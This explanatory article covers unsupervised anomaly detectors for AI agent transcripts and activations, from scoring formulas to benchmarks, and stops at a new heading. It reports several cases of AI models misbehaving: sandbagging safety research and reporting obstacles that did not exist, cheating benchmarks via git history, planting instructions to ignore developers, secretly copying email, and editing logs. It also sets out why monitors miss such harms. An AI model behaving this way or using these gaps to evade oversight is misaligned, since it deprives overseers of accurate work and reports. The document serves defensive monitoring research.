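# Unsupervised anomaly and novelty detection over AI model transcripts and activations

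## What are unsupervised detectors meant to find?

Anomaly detection uses statistics and machine learning to find observations that depart from some notion of normal. Banks use it to catch card fraud, factories to catch failing machines, and network administrators to catch intruders. Researchers now apply the same methods to AI agents. An agent is a program in which a large language model (a neural network that produces text) works through a task over many steps, running commands, opening files and searching the web. Agents can do damage that their developers neither wanted nor expected, and a detector that flags anything unusual might catch it.

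An unsupervised detector can work on transcripts or activations. A *transcript* is the recorded text of a model's run: the messages, the model's reasoning where the developer logs it, and the tool calls and their results. *Activations* are the vectors a network computes at its internal layers as it processes an input. Detection is *unsupervised* when the detector gets no labelled examples of harm. It gets examples of ordinary behaviour, or a large collection of past behaviour, and scores new examples by how much they differ. *Novelty detection* refers to much the same methods.

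### Harms that nobody has described

Most monitoring of AI agents is supervised, meaning that somebody first decides what to look for. The simplest monitor is a rule, such as an alert whenever an agent contacts a blocked address. A classifier learns from labelled examples to separate harmful transcripts from harmless ones. An AI judge is a language model that reads a transcript with written instructions about what counts as suspicious. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, AI companies usually have separate models review transcripts after the agent has acted, and human reviewers examine whatever the models flag. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a version with several layers. Its AI reviewer checks for signs of deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI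 Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

People write such lists of harms from what they have already seen or imagined, and they build their tests the same way. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company often creates a fixed set of test tasks once it has identified a failure mode, and acknowledges that it cannot put a model in every possible environment. OpenAI and Anthropic test their monitors on what GovAI calls synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain a harmful action. A good result on these transcripts applies only to the kinds of harm that someone thought to include.

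*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives a small demonstration of the problem. SWE-bench is a benchmark in which an agent must repair a known fault in a piece of software. On some tasks the project's stored history already contained the repair, and some agents found it by running `git log`, a standard command that lists past changes, and copied it. Zhong and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to judge one such action, and it rated the action as not suspicious, calling it "a routine investigation step". When they also gave it the report that described the loophole, it recognised the problem. This is one action and one judge, and they do not claim that judges will always be unreliable. The judge could evidently read the action well enough, but without the report it had no reason to treat the action as suspicious.

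Several of OpenAI's own disclosures in 2026 concern behaviour that would have been hard to list in advance. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* reports that an unreleased model wrote stray instructions into 27 of its own working summaries, including an instruction for the next instance to ignore the developer's messages. This happened on 18 July, and OpenAI discovered it on 9 August. The company described the behaviour as extremely rare and could see no obvious reward that would explain it. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true* describes another case, in which an agent whose context had been reset wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. Most people would list secret copying of data as a risk, but the circumstances were odd, and OpenAI remains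 unsure of the cause.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI's account of a third case, in which the company's flagship model added unnecessary prerequisites, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist when it worked on safety research. In most of these sessions, the model's written reasoning showed no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's misalignment monitors were running but did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. Researchers noticed it themselves.

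According to The Indian Express, METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, lists four ways a monitor that checks each action can fail: the action may fall outside the monitoring criteria, the monitor may never see it, the action may evade detection, or a human reviewer may wrongly clear it. Unsupervised detection mainly addresses the first. It cannot flag an action that no log contains, and a reviewer can wrongly clear an anomaly as easily as any other alert.

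In unsupervised detection, the developer describes normal behaviour rather than harm, or infers it from data, and treats departures as worth a look. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard reasons for this approach. Labelled anomalies often do not exist, and those that do seldom represent the whole class, because it includes anything that is not normal. A classifier trained on ten kinds of fraud may miss an eleventh. For activations, Erik Jenner's *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* describes an approach that aims to flag outputs a model produces for unusual internal reasons. It assumes that the model's behaviour on a set of trusted inputs is normal. Jenner notes that if researchers also had labels for the untrusted inputs, the problem would be an ordinary supervised one.

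*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) observes that supervised classifiers do well on agent transcripts when developers have enough labelled failures, though developers need those labels both to train a classifier and to choose between versions of it.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Every unsupervised detector needs *reference data*, the examples that define what it treats as normal, and a way to compare new examples with them. Detectors for text usually start by converting each text into an *embedding*, a vector that lies close to those of texts with similar meanings. Activations are already vectors. The detector then uses the vectors to compute an *anomaly score*, a number that is higher the less an example resembles the reference data.

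Ruff and colleagues define an anomaly as any point x for which p(x) ≤ τ, where p is the probability density of normal behaviour and τ is a small cut-off. Anomalies therefore lie where normal examples are scarce. One natural score is −log p(x), which is large where p(x) is small. Nobody knows p for language model transcripts, so real detectors estimate it or use a substitute.

The detector flags every example whose score is above a *threshold*. Suppose a company runs a detector over 1,000 transcripts, 10 of them harmful, and gets these (invented) results.

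| | Harmful | Normal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 99 | 105 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 891 | 895 |
| All | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The *false-alarm rate* is the share of normal transcripts that the detector flags, here 99 out of 990, or 10%. The *detection rate* is the share of harmful transcripts that it flags, here 6 out of 10, or 60%, which leaves a miss rate of 40%. Both rates are easy to confuse with the share of flagged transcripts that are harmful, which is 6 out of 105. The reviewer reads 17 or 18 flagged transcripts for each harmful one, even though the false-alarm rate is only 10%, because normal transcripts outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1. A lower threshold would catch more of the ten harmful transcripts but would also give the reviewer more to read.

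Both rates change with the threshold, so researchers often report a single number that does not depend on it. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random anomalous example scores above a random normal one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In an evaluation of harm detection, the harmful examples count as the anomalous ones. The table therefore gives 10 × 990 = 9,900 pairs of one harmful and one harmless transcript, and AUROC is the share of pairs in which the harmful transcript scores higher. The four counts in the table are not enough to calculate AUROC, which could be anywhere from 0.54 to 0.96 depending on how the transcripts rank within the flagged and unflagged groups.

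Two detectors with similar AUROCs can also differ widely in how much they catch at a low false-alarm rate. Zhong and colleagues tested AI judges on agents that cheat at impossible coding tasks. GPT-4o-mini had an AUROC of 0.619, somewhat better than chance, but caught none of the cheating at a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms. GPT-4.1 had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.679, and caught 36% at the same false-alarm rate. These were supervised judges with instructions to look for cheating, but the same problem applies to AUROC for any score. A company that can review only a few transcripts in a hundred needs to know the detection rate at that false-alarm rate, for which AUROC is a poor substitute.

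### Unusual, new and harmful

The table sorts transcripts into harmful and normal, but an anomaly score with the condition p(x) ≤ τ measures only difference from reference data, not harm. The word "anomaly" also covers several kinds of difference, which Ruff and colleagues illustrate with a reference distribution of cats. A dog is an anomaly in the narrow sense because it comes from a different distribution. A cat of a rare breed is an outlier, an improbable member of the reference distribution. A new breed of cat is a novelty, a sign that the distribution itself has changed. Ruff and colleagues then reasonably set these distinctions aside because the same methods detect all three, but they are harder to ignore when deciding what to do about a flagged AI agent.

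Behaviour can be rare without being new or harmful. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (2026) reports an example from a healthcare security leader, about a person rather than an agent. An authorised user may open the organisation's systems several times in three months, then stay away for six months or a year. A system that treats a return after a long absence as suspicious will flag this user, who is only doing their job.

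A new behaviour can be harmless, and it can also be common. For example, Zhong and colleagues point out that a model may simply prefer a different way of debugging code. If a company moves all its users to such a model, the new behaviour will appear throughout its transcripts within a day. A detector whose reference data predate the switch will then give the behaviour a high score thousands of times, even though it is now ordinary.

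The awkward case for the whole approach is behaviour that is harmful and otherwise unremarkable. An agent that leaves out a step, perhaps a check that the user asked for, and then reports the task as complete has failed in a way that could matter a good deal. But an omission barely changes the shape of a run, according to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, because it looks like ordinary text and ordinary tool use. Chetan Arora, a software and cybersecurity specialist at Monash University, gave The Indian Express a list of behaviours that current monitors tend to miss, and much of it is of this type: slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic, coordination that only shows at the level of the group, and the use of an authorised tool for a purpose that nobody intended. (The remaining item, an agent that edits its own logs, is worse, because it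 corrupts the data that the detector would score.)

An anomaly score alone does not show whether a model's behavior is harmful. How often high scores coincide with harm has to be measured, and it depends heavily on what data the detector examines and what it compares that data with.

### Normal compared with what?

What counts as normal depends heavily on context. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a mean daily temperature below freezing, which would be an anomaly in the Amazon rainforest but not in the Antarctic. For an agent, the context is largely its assignment. Help Net Security notes that a log entry can show that an agent opened a file, but that the assignment is needed to explain whether it had a reason to. Security teams appear to find this hard. In the Abnormal AI survey that the article reports, nearly half of the respondents rated their organisations not at all effective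 at establishing and maintaining baselines for agents, while about two in five rated them very or extremely effective. These are self-assessments in a security vendor's survey, and the split may reflect differences in the respondents' standards as much as differences in their systems.

A common reference is a set of runs that went well. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) trains its detector only on successful runs and looks for the step where a failed run departs from them. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) likewise fits its monitors only on healthy episodes. This approach suits the search for breakdowns better than the search for cheating, because a run can succeed by cheating. An agent that copies the answer out of `git log` passes the tests, and its transcript enters the reference data as an example of normal behaviour unless someone checks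 more than the run's results.

Using last month's traffic as reference data takes less work because nobody has to vet it, and it reveals sudden changes. But whatever agents were already doing last month counts as normal, good or bad. Gradual change is also harder to detect. Arora told The Indian Express that an agent's reach can grow as it gains access to more tools, without any single moment that looks like an incident. If the company refreshes its reference data every month, each month's small expansion becomes part of the baseline for the next.

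Transcripts can also be compared with those of an earlier model. Zhong and colleagues cite METR's finding that powerful models, starting with OpenAI's o3, exploited flaws in their tests in far more sophisticated ways than weaker models had. Comparison with an older model makes that behaviour stand out, along with every harmless change of style, but it doesn't reveal bad habits that both models share.

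The last option is to compare the same model across different tasks. A loophole in one benchmark then shows up as behaviour that the model displays only on that benchmark. A comparison like this revealed GPT-6 Astra's underperformance, although OpenAI designed it as a deliberate test and used no anomaly detector. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the hidden grading items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as capabilities work, according to the account that Mowshowitz quotes. A 10% score in a single session could be put down to a hard task or a clumsy attempt. The gap is visible only when the two framings are compared, and someone had to suspect that the safety framing mattered before choosing that comparison. An unsupervised detector needs no description of the harm, but choosing its reference data can still require some idea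 of what the harm might be.

Whoever builds a detector must also choose whether it scores single actions, whole transcripts or groups of agents. Ruff and colleagues define a group anomaly as a set of points that are anomalous together, even though each may look normal alone. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, fits this definition as Arora reads it. Roughly 700 OpenAI agents took part, and in Arora's view none looked suspicious individually. A detector that scored them one at a time could have missed the attack even with an excellent model of normal behaviour.

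The ambitious hope is that unsupervised detectors can act as a safety net for unknown harms, including Jenner's example of a model that behaves well throughout training and turns on its operators once it is able to take over. Zhong and colleagues have a more modest goal. Their tool only ranks material for human review, and they judge it by how many actions a person must read before finding a real problem. Whether a detector works as a safety net depends on what share of unanticipated harms it catches, but a tool can meet Zhong and colleagues' goal while missing most of them.

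## How does a detector measure how unusual something is?

Each example is now a vector x of d numbers, where d is often in the thousands, and the detector scores new vectors against the n vectors in its reference data. Nearly every method assumes that most normal examples occupy a small region of the space of possible vectors, which Ruff and colleagues call the concentration assumption. Methods differ mainly in the shape they assume this region has.

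### Distance from the average

The simplest score is the ordinary distance from x to the mean μ of the reference data, ‖x − μ‖. It treats normal behaviour as equally spread out in every direction. Real features seldom have equal spreads, and Ruff and colleagues warn that features with wide ranges can dominate the distance and hide anomalies in the others.

The *Mahalanobis distance* corrects for this by measuring each departure against the spread of the reference data in the same direction:

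D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Σ is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each feature and how much each pair of features varies together. For uncorrelated features, the formula divides each feature's difference from its mean by that feature's standard deviation, squares the results, adds them and takes the square root. Suppose two uncorrelated features have mean 0 and standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. The point (10, 0) is one standard deviation from the mean on the first feature, so it scores 1. The point (0, 0.5) is five standard deviations from the mean on the second, so it scores 5, although its ordinary distance from the mean is only a twentieth of the first point's.

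A detector can also account for correlations between features. If long agent runs normally open many files, a long run that opens very few can score high even though neither its length nor its file count is unusual on its own.

The Mahalanobis distance gives the same ranking as the density of a Gaussian (the multi-dimensional bell curve) with the same mean and covariance:

−log p(x) = ½ D(x)² + ½ log det Σ + (d/2) log 2π

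Only the first term depends on x, so the score assumes that normal data form a single cloud with elliptical contours. If the reference data mix coding sessions with customer-service chats, the mean may fall in a gap between the two, and a strange transcript in that gap will look normal.

Σ also has to come from data, and with fewer examples than dimensions the usual estimate breaks down. The sample covariance S of 500 examples with 4,096 dimensions shows variation in at most 499 directions. In the other 3,597 or more, the reference data do not vary at all, so S has no inverse and the formula cannot produce a score. *Covariance shrinkage* blends S with a simpler matrix, often one that assigns the average variance v to every direction:

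Σ̂ = (1 − λ)S + λvI, with λ between 0 and 1

Every direction now has a variance of at least λv, so the inverse exists. But a departure of size δ in a direction where the reference data never varied adds δ²/(λv) to the squared score, so λ determines how much those thousands of directions count. A harmful behaviour might show up in those directions, and the reference data contain no information about how much variation is normal in them.

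Shrinkage can undo the correction for spread. In the two-feature example, the average variance is about 50, so λ = 0.1 raises the second feature's variance from 0.01 to about 5. The point (0, 0.5) then scores only 0.22, while (10, 0) still scores about 1. Rescaling both features to a standard deviation of 1 before shrinking prevents this particular reversal.

### Densities without a fixed shape

*Kernel density estimation* drops the single cloud. It places a small bump K, usually a Gaussian of width h, on each reference example and averages the bumps:

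p̂(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ K_h(x − xᵢ)

The estimate can follow any number of clusters of any shape if the reference examples are close enough together for their bumps to overlap. Splitting each of 20 features into a high and a low half gives more than a million regions. With thousands of features, nearly all regions contain no reference examples, and the estimate depends heavily on the width h.

A *normalising flow* is a neural network f that learns a reversible map from x to a new vector z, chosen so that the normal data follow a simple distribution in the new space, usually a standard Gaussian. The density of x is then

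log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The last term accounts for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. The method assumes that a smooth, reversible map can turn normal data into the simple distribution, and that there is enough data to learn this map. If f stretches space by the same factor everywhere, the last term is constant, and with a Gaussian target the score depends only on how far f(x) is from the Gaussian's centre. *On Uniformly Scaling Flows* (2025) connects flows of this type with Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map normal examples close to a fixed centre and scores inputs by their distance from it.

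More flexible estimators do not always do better. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared several on the internal features of ResNet-18, an image classifier. They used three reference datasets and tested each against both similar and very different images. Kernel density estimation had AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.61. A much cruder model, a Gaussian with no correlations between features, reached 0.67 to 0.77. A diffusion model, a generative network trained to remove noise, scored 0.87 and 0.92 on the reference dataset with 10 image categories, but only 0.52 and 0.64 on the one with 200. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small to learn such a varied distribution.

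### Distance to neighbours

A detector can skip the density and look only at nearby reference examples. The *k-th nearest neighbour* score is

s(x) = ‖x − x₍ₖ₎‖

where x₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest reference example to x. It assumes only that normal examples have close neighbours. In the ResNet-18 comparison it scored between 0.80 and 0.93, well ahead of the simple density estimates. Järve and colleagues nonetheless describe both this score and the Mahalanobis distance as stand-ins for density, since a point far from everything else is in a sparse region.

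One threshold has to cover the whole space, which causes problems if some kinds of normal behaviour vary more than others. Password-reset chats may be nearly identical while research sessions differ widely, so a threshold loose enough for the research sessions will miss a fairly unusual password reset.

The *local outlier factor* addresses this by comparing the density around x with the density around its neighbours. Goodge, Hooi and colleagues (2021), in *LUNAR*, set out the calculation. It first defines a distance from x to a neighbour y that can never be smaller than y's distance to its own k-th neighbour:

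reach(x, y) = max{‖y − y₍ₖ₎‖, ‖x − y‖}

The local density of x, written lrd(x), is 1 divided by the average reach from x to its k neighbours. The score is then the average density of the neighbours divided by the density of x:

LOF(x) = (1/k) Σ lrd(y) / lrd(x), summed over the k neighbours y

A value near 1 means x is about as crowded as its neighbours, and a value of 3 means its neighbours are on average three times as crowded as x. The odd password reset now stands out because its neighbours are packed tightly.

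The scores depend on k. Goodge and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 points in four clusters, with 15 stray points scattered around them. With a small k, empty regions far from the clusters received low scores, because the nearest points were strays with equally sparse surroundings. With a large k, the method marked the smallest cluster as anomalous because it had fewer than k members. At k = 50, it would do the same to a legitimate task that accounts for only 20 transcripts in the reference data. Goodge and colleagues point out that there is no straightforward way to find the best k without labelled anomalies.

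### Reconstruction error

An *autoencoder* consists of two networks. The encoder g compresses x into fewer numbers, and the decoder h tries to rebuild x from them. The developer trains both on normal data and uses the rebuilding error as the score:

s(x) = ‖x − h(g(x))‖²

This method assumes that normal data vary in a limited number of ways, which the compressed version can capture, and that the networks will rebuild anything else badly. The second assumption can fail when there is too little compression, because the network may simply learn to copy its input, including anomalies.

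The problem is easiest to see in the linear version, principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the reference data vary most and scores x by the part of it that lies outside them. With the two features above, it would keep the first and drop the second. The point (1000, 0) is a hundred standard deviations from the mean, so the Mahalanobis distance would flag it, but principal component analysis would reconstruct it perfectly and give it a score of zero.

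### Likelihood is not familiarity

Language models offer a score that needs no embedding. They split text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to each token given those before it. *Perplexity* summarises how predictable a text of N tokens is:

PPL = exp[−(1/N) Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)]

A perplexity of 1 means the model predicted every token with certainty. A perplexity of 20 means it was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Using perplexity as an anomaly score assumes that the model's predictions represent normal behaviour. A general-purpose model's predictions represent its training text, so a company would usually have to train the model further on the company's own reference transcripts.

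Even a perfect model of normal transcripts would assign low probability to some ordinary text. For example, Git labels each saved change to a piece of software with 40 characters, each with 16 possible values. These labels are common in coding transcripts, but they look random, so no model can give a new one a probability much higher than 1 in 2¹⁶⁰. Averaging over tokens can also make a detector miss harmful text, because a short harmful command barely changes the perplexity of a 50,000-token transcript. If the agent's own model does the scoring, it will tend to assign high probability to any behaviour it is inclined to produce, including harmful behaviour.

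A high likelihood does not prove that an input resembles the training data. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a normalising flow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then tested it on photographs of house numbers. The flow assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers, which averaged 2.389 bits per dimension, than to new CIFAR-10 photographs, which averaged 3.464 (a lower figure means a more likely image). Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image. Two other types of generative model gave the same result. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to the CIFAR-10 photographs.

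*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that unfamiliar data tend to get high likelihoods when they are "simpler" than the training data. The geometry of high-dimensional space can also help explain why unusual examples get high likelihoods. Suppose the data follow a Gaussian with d independent features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The squared distance of a random example from the mean averages d, with a standard deviation of √(2d). With 4,096 features, almost every example is therefore between about 61 and 67 units from the mean. The density is highest at the mean, so an example there would get the lowest possible anomaly score despite being unlike all the others.

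*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed testing whether the likelihood is typical rather than whether it is high. For a single example x, the test flags x if −log p(x) is far above or below its average over normal data. It caught the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult cases. For text, a two-sided test like this could flag an agent stuck in a loop that prints the same line hundreds of times, which would look exceptionally normal by perplexity alone.

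### A change of coordinates

Better estimates of the density might seem to be the cure for these failures. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that they are not, because even the true density depends on how the data are written down. If f is a reversible change of coordinates and z = f(x), the density in the new coordinates is

p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

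The density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where f pushes them together, even though the examples are the same and no information has been lost.

Suppose that agent runs last 20 minutes on average and follow an exponential distribution, p(x) = (1/20)e^(−x/20). A six-second run has nearly 150 times the density of a 100-minute run, so the 100-minute run is the anomaly. Recording the logarithm of the duration instead, which is very common, reverses this ranking even if there is no estimation error. The density of the logarithm is proportional to x·p(x), so the six-second run now has about a seventh of the density of the 100-minute run.

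The cumulative distribution function F(x), the share of runs that last no longer than x, gives a more extreme case. Let u = F(x), so that each run is replaced by its position in the ranking from shortest to longest. The slope of F at x is p(x), and the formula gives

p_U(u) = p(x) / p(x) = 1

Every run now has the same density, so neither a low-density rule nor a typicality test can pick any of them out. Le Lan and Dinh extend the construction to many dimensions and prove that a reversible change of coordinates can make the densities rank points in essentially any desired order. Even if the data are forced into a standard Gaussian, in two or more dimensions a further map can swap the densities of a chosen normal point and a chosen anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

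Distances also depend on how the data are represented. The Mahalanobis distance, unlike ordinary Euclidean distance, stays the same under a change of units or any other reversible linear map, but taking logarithms of the data changes both. Le Lan and Dinh observe that the way a developer divides text into tokens likewise affects the probabilities.

Le Lan and Dinh argue that a method with unlimited data should give the same result in any coordinates, as an ideal supervised classifier would. A reasonable objection is that developers do not choose coordinates at random, let alone to mislead their own detectors, and Le Lan and Dinh concede that deliberate tampering is rare. Their proof shows that when density scores succeed, they do so partly because of the choice of coordinates, but it does not show that they usually fail.

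### What the representation contributes

Järve and colleagues point out that low density is the best possible score if anomalies are spread evenly over the space. At any given false-alarm rate, the rule that detects the most anomalies ranks examples by the ratio p_A(x)/p(x), where p_A is the density of anomalies. If anomalies are spread evenly, p_A is constant, so the ratio is largest where p(x) is smallest. A change of coordinates doesn't affect the ratio, because it multiplies both densities by the same factor, but anomalies that are spread evenly in one coordinate system may not be in another. A developer who picks an embedding and flags low-density points is therefore making an implicit guess about where anomalies lie.

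Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, found that a modern diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 pixels still gave images of house numbers higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 photographs. A diffusion model trained on ResNet-18 features of the same photographs separated the two sets much better. They then compared networks that convert images into vectors, and the choice of representation mattered far more than the choice of scoring formula. With a large collection of everyday photographs as reference data, the likelihood score had an average AUROC of 0.64 on features from a network called MAE and 0.93 on features from one called DINOv2. On the DINOv2 features, a nearest-neighbour score and a linear reconstruction score both came within about 0.01 of the likelihood score.

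A representation that works well for one purpose may work poorly for another. Ding and colleagues also tried to detect tumours in microscope images, using tumour-free tissue as reference data. The likelihood score reached 0.89 with features from a network trained on tissue images, but only 0.61 with features from one trained on ordinary photographs.

Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023) argue in *No Free Lunch* that a representation that captures everything makes anomalies harder to detect. In their model, normal data are a Gaussian with d independent features of standard deviation 1, and anomalies differ only by a shift of Δ in one feature. The squared distance from the mean averages d for normal examples and d + Δ² for anomalies, but its standard deviation among normal examples is √(2d). Each irrelevant feature adds noise but no signal, so the gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm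 rate shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

Irrelevant features can make anomalies much harder to detect at realistic feature counts. Suppose an anomaly shifts one feature by five standard deviations, and the threshold allows 5% false alarms. A detector that uses only that feature catches more than 99% of anomalies. With 100 features it catches about half, and with 4,096 about 9%, when flagging examples at random would catch 5%. The loss may be smaller on real activations, because their features are correlated and an anomaly may affect many at once. Still, a transcript's embedding captures its topic, tone, language and length, which can all vary for reasons unrelated to harm.

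Reiss and colleagues found signs of the same problem in real data. On medical records with eight attributes, a nearest-neighbour detector of diabetes improved as they added the four most relevant attributes and got worse as they added the rest. On celebrity photographs, they looked for unusual hair colours, hairstyles and beards. Nearest-neighbour scores had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.63, while a linear classifier trained on the same features with labelled anomalies reached 0.80 to 0.94. The features contained the relevant information, but the distance calculation gave it too little weight.

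Guidance about which attributes matter can help a detector, but it can also backfire. In a test on photographs of faces, the detector had to find people who were absent from the reference data. Its features gave a nearest-neighbour AUROC of 0.999 when trained to distinguish identities, but only 0.728 when trained to distinguish the angle of the head.

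## How are unusual transcripts found from their text?

The simplest method converts each text into a single embedding and applies a standard anomaly score to it. In *Text-ADBench*, Xiao and Fan (2025) tested ten scores with 33 kinds of embedding on 12 datasets, including news stories, film reviews, emails and encyclopaedia entries. In each dataset they treated some categories of text as normal and others as anomalies, and trained the detectors only on normal texts.

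When Xiao and Fan paired each score with its best embedding on each dataset, the nearest-neighbour score had the highest average AUROC, at 0.907. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the normal data, reached 0.897, and an autoencoder 0.895. But picking the best embedding requires labelled anomalies, which a company looking for unknown harms would not have. Averaged over all 33 embeddings, the autoencoder was highest at 0.789, just ahead of the local outlier factor (0.783) and nearest neighbours (0.777). No score was best on every dataset. *TAD-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that covers spam, fake news and offensive language, attributes a similar finding to an earlier comparison.

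The kind of anomaly mattered more than which of the leading scores was used. With one category of encyclopaedia entry as normal and four others as anomalies, the nearest-neighbour score averaged between 0.84 and 0.95 across embeddings. It averaged only 0.57 when the normal texts were positive film reviews and the anomalies were negative ones. A new subject was also hard to detect when the normal texts already covered many subjects. The average was 0.59 with 19 internet discussion groups as normal and for-sale adverts as the anomaly. An AI company's traffic probably resembles the discussion groups more than a single category of encyclopaedia entry.

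Xiao and Fan also gave two small language models 100 normal texts and asked them to rate how abnormal new ones were. One, Mistral-7B, had an AUROC of 0.73 on one set of film reviews and 0.82 on another, while nearest neighbours on a related model's embeddings scored about 0.54 on both. But across all datasets, Mistral-7B averaged 0.56, against 0.79 for nearest neighbours. Embeddings evidently represent a text's topic much better than its attitude. This is a problem when monitoring agents, because an agent that repairs a test and one that rigs it can produce text about the same subject.

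### Detectors trained on normal runs

Averaging embeddings across steps can hide a single odd step, as averaging perplexity can. If a detector averages the embeddings of n steps, a step that differs from normal by δ moves the average by only δ/n, which is 2% of δ in a 50-step run.

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) tested standard detectors on averages of this kind. Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into copies of ordinary agent runs. In one example, an agent changing a customer's phone plan also searches for new applications to download. About 46% of the test runs were anomalous. Of the runs that a one-class support vector machine flagged, 45% were anomalous, compared with 43% for an isolation forest, which scores examples by how easily random splits isolate them. Neither did better than flagging runs at random. A variational autoencoder, a probabilistic version of the autoencoder,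 was much more precise but caught only 57% of the anomalies.

Advani's own detector keeps the steps in order. A recurrent neural network processes the step embeddings one at a time, compresses the run into 128 numbers and reconstructs the sequence from them. A second network compresses the task description, and training moves each task's vector towards the vector of its run and away from the vectors of other tasks' runs. A run can therefore score high because its steps form an unusual sequence or because they do not suit the task. After training on 5,752 ordinary runs, the detector caught 91% of the anomalies, and 94% of the runs it flagged were anomalous. These figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

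This is a large improvement, but the test was fairly easy. A language model wrote the anomalies on request, and Advani used similar synthetic anomalies to choose the threshold. The detector also caught 86% of 3,802 runs from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 failed runs by multi-agent systems. Neither collection contained normal runs, so a detector that flagged everything from an unfamiliar source would have scored 100%. Accuracy also fell on runs of more than ten steps, and ten steps is short for current coding agents.

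*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) used statistics about each run as well as its text. The study covered applications in which several language-model agents pass work to one another, with more than 2,000 simulated normal runs of each application. One autoencoder learned to rebuild the sequence of text embeddings, and another learned to rebuild figures such as running time and the number of tokens each agent used. A third combined the compressed versions from the first two. The table compares this combined detector with GPT-4o acting as a judge.

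| Failure | Detector: caught | Detector: false alarms | AI judge: caught | AI judge: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page that traps agents in a loop | 94% | 6% | 97% | 87% |
| Malicious user prompts | 84% | 24% | 90% | 49% |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 65% | 12% | 21% | 6% |
| Social bias | 65% | 33% | 93% | 11% |
| False information in the agents' database | 61% | 65% | 89% | 30% |

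The combined detector did best on the web page, which made agents follow many links and so changed the length and cost of the run. False information in a database may not change either, and in that case the combined detector flagged normal runs slightly more often than corrupted ones. The autoencoder that used only text caught 71% of those corrupted runs, with a false alarm rate of 28%. Solomon and colleagues used labelled failures to set the thresholds, but the combined detector still flagged 27% of normal runs on average.

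*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* describes a detector that needs no labelled failures even to set its threshold, and that scores a run while it is still in progress. At each step, the detector predicts the next step's features from the steps so far and measures the prediction error, or surprise, q. It then adds up the surprise over time:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z(q_t) − κ)

Here z(q_t) is the surprise at step t, standardised against healthy runs, and κ is a fixed allowance that the detector subtracts at every step. If κ is 0.5 and the alarm sounds when S exceeds 4, nine consecutive steps with a standardised surprise of 1 would trigger the alarm, although none of them is remarkable alone. After an isolated surprise, the allowance brings S back towards zero. The detector keeps separate totals for the text, the model's uncertainty about its tokens, and the tool calls, and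 uses the highest of the three.

The experiments covered 2,823 runs, and most of the failures were caused deliberately. Across nine collections of runs with real tools, the detector caught between 48% and 100% of agents stuck in loops, but at most 20% of cases in which an agent received the wrong document. It also missed slow changes of goal, because each step still followed predictably from the one before. In a small sample of 30 runs, 11 failed without any interference, and the detector scored the failed runs below healthy ones more often than not, with AUROCs of 0.31 to 0.42.

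On 1,882 runs that other researchers had collected, the detector had an AUROC of 0.745. At a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, however, it caught 4.8% of failures, no more than random flagging would. Most failed runs in this collection ended within three steps of the first error, which left little time for the total to build up. The detector's performance also depended heavily on which model's runs it was fitted to. When fitted to Qwen 2.5 runs, it flagged 75% of healthy Llama 3.1 runs. Refitting it to healthy Llama runs raised the AUROC from 0.527 to 0.885.

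Checks for specific errors, where they could be written, were more reliable than the anomaly detector. A program that recomputed an agent's stated total from its tool results caught 60% of failures on one set of tasks, with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. The anomaly detector caught 54% of the same failures and raised 11 false alarms. Any advantage of the detector would have to come from failures that nobody has written a check for.

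### Comparing groups of runs

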